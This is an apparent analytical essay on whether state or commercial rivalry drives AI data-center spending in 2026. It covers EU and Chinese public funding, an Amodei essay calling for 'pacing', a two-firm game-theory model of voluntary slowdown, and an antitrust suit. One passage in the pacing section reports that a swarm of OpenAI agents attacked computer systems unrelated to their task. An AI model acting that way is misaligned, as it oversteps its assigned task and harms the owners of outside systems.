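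The EU program's €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) is what the four American hyperscalers spend in about two and a half weeks. Spread over four years, it would be about 0.04 percent of the EU's GDP a year, a tenth of Apollo's peak share of American GDP. Taxpayers won't provide all of it, since the Commission has planned the gigafactories as partnerships with private companies. But its purpose is plainly political. Governments chose the program because they don't want to depend on American and Chinese computing, whereas a company that only wanted cheap compute might build where electricity is cheaper.

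### Scoring the American build-out

The table compares the American build-out with what a state-driven race would look like.

| Mark | In a state-driven race | In the United States in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Companies, investors and customers, with some federal help | No |
| Who owns the assets | The government | Cloud companies, their landlords and lenders | No |
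| What they buy | Things only a government wants | General computing capacity, mostly for business use | Mostly no |
| Pooling | One program with shared results | Rival labs that keep their methods secret from each other | No |
| Prices and profits | Spending continues when profits disappear | Demand hasn't fallen far enough to find out | Untested |
| Secrecy | Hidden budgets | Quarterly accounts, plus some classified use | Mostly no |
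| Timing | Jumps after a rival state's moves | Mostly follows new products, orders and deliveries | Mostly no |

Counting each row as separate evidence would overstate the case, because the marks overlap. Whoever pays for a data center usually owns it, so the first two rows are nearly one piece of evidence. "What they buy" is also a weak mark for AI, since the same chips can be used to run a chatbot or to plan a military operation.

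Timing was hard to score because the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Going by the dates alone, either event could have caused the hyperscalers' jump in spending in 2024. But the companies announced changes to their 2026 budgets with their quarterly results, and Microsoft's cut followed late deliveries, not a foreign government's action. The release of DeepSeek's cheap model in January 2025 fits both explanations, because it was a competing product from a rival country.

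A secret government program could change some of these scores. Grogan argues that military AI is splitting off into a classified branch whose abilities the public can't see. A small program could easily escape notice, but a very large one would be hard to hide. If it cost $50 billion a year and spent 65 percent of that on servers, it would need about $32 billion of hardware, a tenth of Nvidia's annual sales at the early 2026 rate. It would also need a great deal of electricity, yet its budget would be only 7 percent of what the four hyperscalers spend.

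### A government that has no need to pay

Someone who thinks states are driving the race can reply that the American government doesn't pay because it doesn't have to. Suppose it wants at least $500 billion a year of AI spending in the country for national power. Companies already spend more than that, so it pays nothing. A government that didn't care about AI would also pay nothing. The two would behave differently only if private spending fell below $500 billion. If it fell to $300 billion, for example, the first government would have to provide the missing $200 billion, while the second would still pay nothing.

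Low public spending during a private boom is therefore weak evidence of what a government wants. But the reply is a weaker defense of the claim that states are driving today's spending. A government that is merely content with what companies spend hasn't set the amount or timing, and companies would presumably spend about the same if the government stopped caring.

The best evidence that states drove the race would be public spending that rises when private spending falls. Europe fits this loosely, since its governments are spending where private spending is low, though the sums are small. China offers a more direct test because its investors have already lost some enthusiasm. By late October 2026, the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, had fallen about 40 percent from its June peak, and AI and chip companies had lost about $480 billion in value, according to *China AI stock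 bubble bursts as STAR 50 plunges 40%* (Chang, 2026).

*Beijing steps in to stem China's stock market decline* (Zhang, 2026) reports that state-backed firms bought 60 billion yuan ($8.9 billion) of shares in July to stem the market's decline. The Straits Times' *China's state support for tech stocks* (2026) adds that a fund tracking the STAR 50 took in a record 13.8 billion yuan, a sign of more state-backed buying. But Beijing supports the stock market in many slumps, whatever the industry, and buying existing shares from nervous investors doesn't pay for new data centers. The purchases were also far too small to replace the private money. The index fell 43 percent between late July and late November, according to Stan.

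Venture capital provides somewhat better evidence. In 2024, when private venture funding was at its lowest in almost a decade, state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new money going into Chinese venture funds, Wang reports. That share can rise just because private investors pull back. For example, if the state invested a steady 40 billion yuan while private investment fell from 60 billion to 9 billion, the state's share would rise from 40 to 82 percent. But Beijing also launched two national funds in 2025, worth 160 billion yuan together, so it does seem to have added money. This is moderate evidence that the Chinese government will fund young AI and chip companies when others won't. It hasn't yet done the same for the largest models, and DeepSeek's latest big round, of $15 billion, had backing from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

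The United States hasn't had a comparable retreat. If one comes, the labs will be a better test than the hyperscalers. Replacing all of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex would take about a tenth of the federal budget, which any government would hesitate to spend. Covering the $40 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2027 would take about half a percent, compared with 2.2 percent for Apollo at its peak, so if Washington let OpenAI run out of money, it would hardly be because it couldn't afford a rescue.

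A government rescue of OpenAI would be ambiguous evidence, since governments also bail out companies to protect lenders and jobs. If the money went mainly to OpenAI's creditors, the rescue would resemble the bank rescues of 2008. It would be much stronger evidence of a race between states if the government required OpenAI to keep training larger models after private investors had decided those models weren't worth the cost.

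## Whether calls to slow AI development changed the spending

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the lab xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. A company is by definition in a commercial race if it would rather go slower but keeps spending because its rivals do. The calls are therefore evidence of a race if the four men meant them and if slower development would also mean less spending.

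*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes steps to pace AI development, none of which requires a company to spend less. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He said AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab with nearly the access of an employee, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek a deal with authoritarian states.

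Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive argued for moving fast instead. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes the advice as "Run as fast as you can". This position is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells the chips used to develop AI.

### What the companies did next

The October capital spending forecasts showed no sign of a slowdown. Amazon and Alphabet still expected to spend much more in 2027, and Microsoft's small cut was due to late deliveries. By Fitzgerald's figures, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its forecast, at least 23 percent more than in the third. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion, at least 41 percent more.

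No company appears to have cut a budget or delayed an order because of the calls to slow down. Orders are rarely public, though, so a small delay could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's own compute commitments rose again in November, and it went ahead with its stock market listing. OpenAI put off its listing to 2027, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported, but its losses are as large as its revenue, so it has other reasons to wait.

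This is weaker evidence that the calls had no effect than it may seem, because data centers take so long to build that most of the fourth quarter's spending follows decisions made long before September. None of the four men runs a hyperscaler. The chair of Google DeepMind can want a slower pace without having any say over Alphabet's construction budget. Any effect would more likely appear in orders for 2028 than in the October forecasts. Fitzgerald qualifies his $1 trillion forecast for 2027 with "barring some serious 'pacing'", so he considers a slowdown possible.

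### Share prices on the Monday after

Investors reacted on September 14, the first trading day after the essay. The index in the table comes from Xinhua, and the other figures come from 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

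| | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10% | Trading in Japan |
| SK Hynix, memory chips | more than −6% | Close in South Korea |
| Nvidia | −3.3% | Close in New York |
| AMD | −4% | Close in New York |
| Amazon | about −1.6% | Morning in New York |
| Meta | about +1.4% | Morning in New York |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | Morning in New York |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | Morning in New York |
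| S&P 500 index | −0.5% | Close in New York |

Shares in chip makers fell, while shares in three of their four largest customers rose. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building capacity and use what they already had, so their cash flow would jump.

But more cash this year doesn't by itself make a company worth more. If Alphabet skips a $10 billion data center that would have brought in $12 billion in today's money, it has more cash but its owners are $2 billion poorer. Its shares should rise on news of a slowdown only if investors think some of the planned building will earn less than it costs. Rivalry could cause that, as in the contest where all four companies would be richer if they all held back, and so could hype. The rise is harder to explain if every data center profitably meets demand.

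One morning of trading is weak evidence. Oil prices and bond yields were also climbing, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Meta may have risen because, as the analyst Dan Ives pointed out, a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give other developers time to catch up. The gains do seem to have lasted, since the S&P sector that includes Alphabet and Meta closed up 2.8 percent while the technology sector fell 1.7 percent.

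SoftBank's fall suggests the opposite. If a joint slowdown would save the labs from an expensive race, OpenAI's backers should have welcomed it. They may have feared that slower progress would make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, or been disappointed by the delayed listing.

### When two companies would slow down together

Luria thought the labs weren't really slowing, because either they all race or they all agree to slow. In a model of voluntary slowdowns that appeared later that month, Fudenberg and Koh find that this reasoning holds only when the danger is neither too low nor too high.

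In the model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Capability is the sum of past speeds, so a year at full speed adds one unit. Safety, meaning the research and institutions that keep AI under control, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the safety level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good. Until then, a company earns

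e^(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a year of its own progress at full speed raises its profit by 65 percent, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 26 percent. If both advance, both gain 22 percent.

Suppose the companies start level, exactly at the safety level. If they pace, they both advance at speed g and never face any risk. If they race, profits grow faster but a disaster arrives at a rate of λ a year. With a discount rate of r, the two choices are worth the following multiples of current yearly profit:

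pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.10 a year, or about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster each year. This condition applies when the risk is constant above the safety level. If the risk grows with the distance above that level, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

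The table uses a discount rate of 30 percent.

| Disaster rate per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

Below 0.10, pacing can't last, because either company can do better by racing, whatever the other does. Between 0.10 and 0.25, both would be better off pacing, but they may still race. A company that slows down alone gives up profit without making the world much safer, since the risk depends on the leading company. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, with other numbers, in which a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader gains some brief safety, loses its lead, and ends up with 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along.

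The upper limit is (1 − g)α, or 0.25 here. It is higher than the lower limit because a company that slows down alone loses the full benefit of its own progress, while a joint slowdown also spares it the harm from its rival's progress. Above the upper limit, a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did, so racing would not be permanent.

Faster safety research helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, one limit falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and the other from 0.25 to 0.10. Patience can also help when the danger grows as a race goes on. A lab that has to raise money every few months is probably less patient than one that funds itself from profits.

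All this assumes that the companies can see each other's progress. In practice, labs use their newest systems internally before releasing them. When the model includes this delay, a company can speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. At a disaster rate of 0.15, pacing survives if the delay is at most about 22 months. At 0.12, the limit is about eight months. Above 0.25, pacing can survive any delay. With any delay, however, racing is also a possible outcome at every level of risk. Embedded evaluators would shorten the delay, so Anthropic's offer to accept them makes sense for a company that wants its rivals to trust it.

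Nobody has measured these quantities for real labs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, 凤凰网 reported. A 10 percent chance over ten years corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.01 a year, a tenth of the rate required for pacing in the example. But a smaller disaster could also end a lab's profits, so the relevant rate may be much higher. The companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the companies also cared about everyone else's losses.

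The model's biggest limitation for a study of spending is its assumption that development costs nothing. It can explain why companies might choose a dangerous speed, but not why they would spend $700 billion a year. If racing cost a fifth of the profit that pacing would leave, the 0.10 limit in the example would drop to 0.06.

The model also has only two companies, whereas real labs have rivals abroad. Ives noted that China is not slowing down, and Roytburg added that the Chinese lab Z.AI raised another $5 billion on the weekend of the essay. If the leaders slowed to half speed while an outsider half a year behind kept going at full speed, the outsider would catch up in a year.

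### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

The calls may be sincere but depend on a change in the law. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In that case, one would expect budgets to stay unchanged until there is a law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump had rejected the September calls, though by November a White House accord had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

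A slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing, the leader waits while the follower catches up, so Anthropic would lose its lead. A rule that held every lab to the same speed would preserve that lead, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". OpenAI's support is harder to explain this way because OpenAI was behind Anthropic by then, but both labs are far ahead of any newcomer.

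Another possible explanation is that the calls are about training, while most capital spending goes to serving customers. A lab that releases a major model every six months would release three in two years instead of four if it had to wait two more months each time, and it could use the same data centers throughout. This would explain Amazon's budget well but Anthropic's less well, because most of Anthropic's compute goes to research.

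The calls are therefore fairly good evidence that the labs feel pushed to develop AI faster than they would like, but weaker evidence that rivalry explains the spending, especially by the cloud companies. The four endorsements are also weaker evidence than four independent admissions would be, because three of them were replies to the same essay.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California. They want to represent all subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

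The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company doesn't benefit from slowing down alone, so it needs some reason to expect that the others will slow down too. Companies could in principle form that expectation just by watching each other. Talking would be much easier, but a lawsuit makes it risky even if the plaintiffs eventually lose.

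Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI could begin the work without waiting for an exemption or legislation. His reply makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the law if it doesn't slow down.

The plaintiffs say in their suit that progress under the alleged agreement would be slower than "competition would otherwise produce", so they assume, as Amodei does, that rivalry makes the labs go faster.

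### Bills that arrive anyway

A lab that was free to slow down would still have to pay for the compute it has ordered. Suppose a lab expects $120 billion of revenue, $70 billion of compute costs and $30 billion of other costs, for a profit of $20 billion. It then delays a model for safety reasons, and revenue comes to only $100 billion. If the lab can cut its compute costs in proportion to revenue, its profit falls by about $8 billion, to $12 billion, but if those costs are fixed, it loses the whole $20 billion profit.

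Long contracts therefore bring real labs closer to the model's assumption that slowing down saves no money. They also make it harder to believe a rival that promises to slow down, because everyone can see that it needs the revenue. Anthropic must still make hundreds of billions of dollars in minimum payments, and Alphabet has even larger purchase commitments. Shorter contracts would have made a slowdown cheaper for both, though their compute would probably have cost more.

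A lab with fixed compute bills can still slow down, because it can use the same machines for something else. If Anthropic trained new models more slowly, it could use some of its research machines to serve customers and rent less expensive short-term compute. It can also give notice on its SpaceX contracts from early 2027. Canceling them would be weak evidence of a slowdown if cheaper long-term capacity had just arrived, but much stronger evidence if Anthropic also cut the share of its compute that goes to research.
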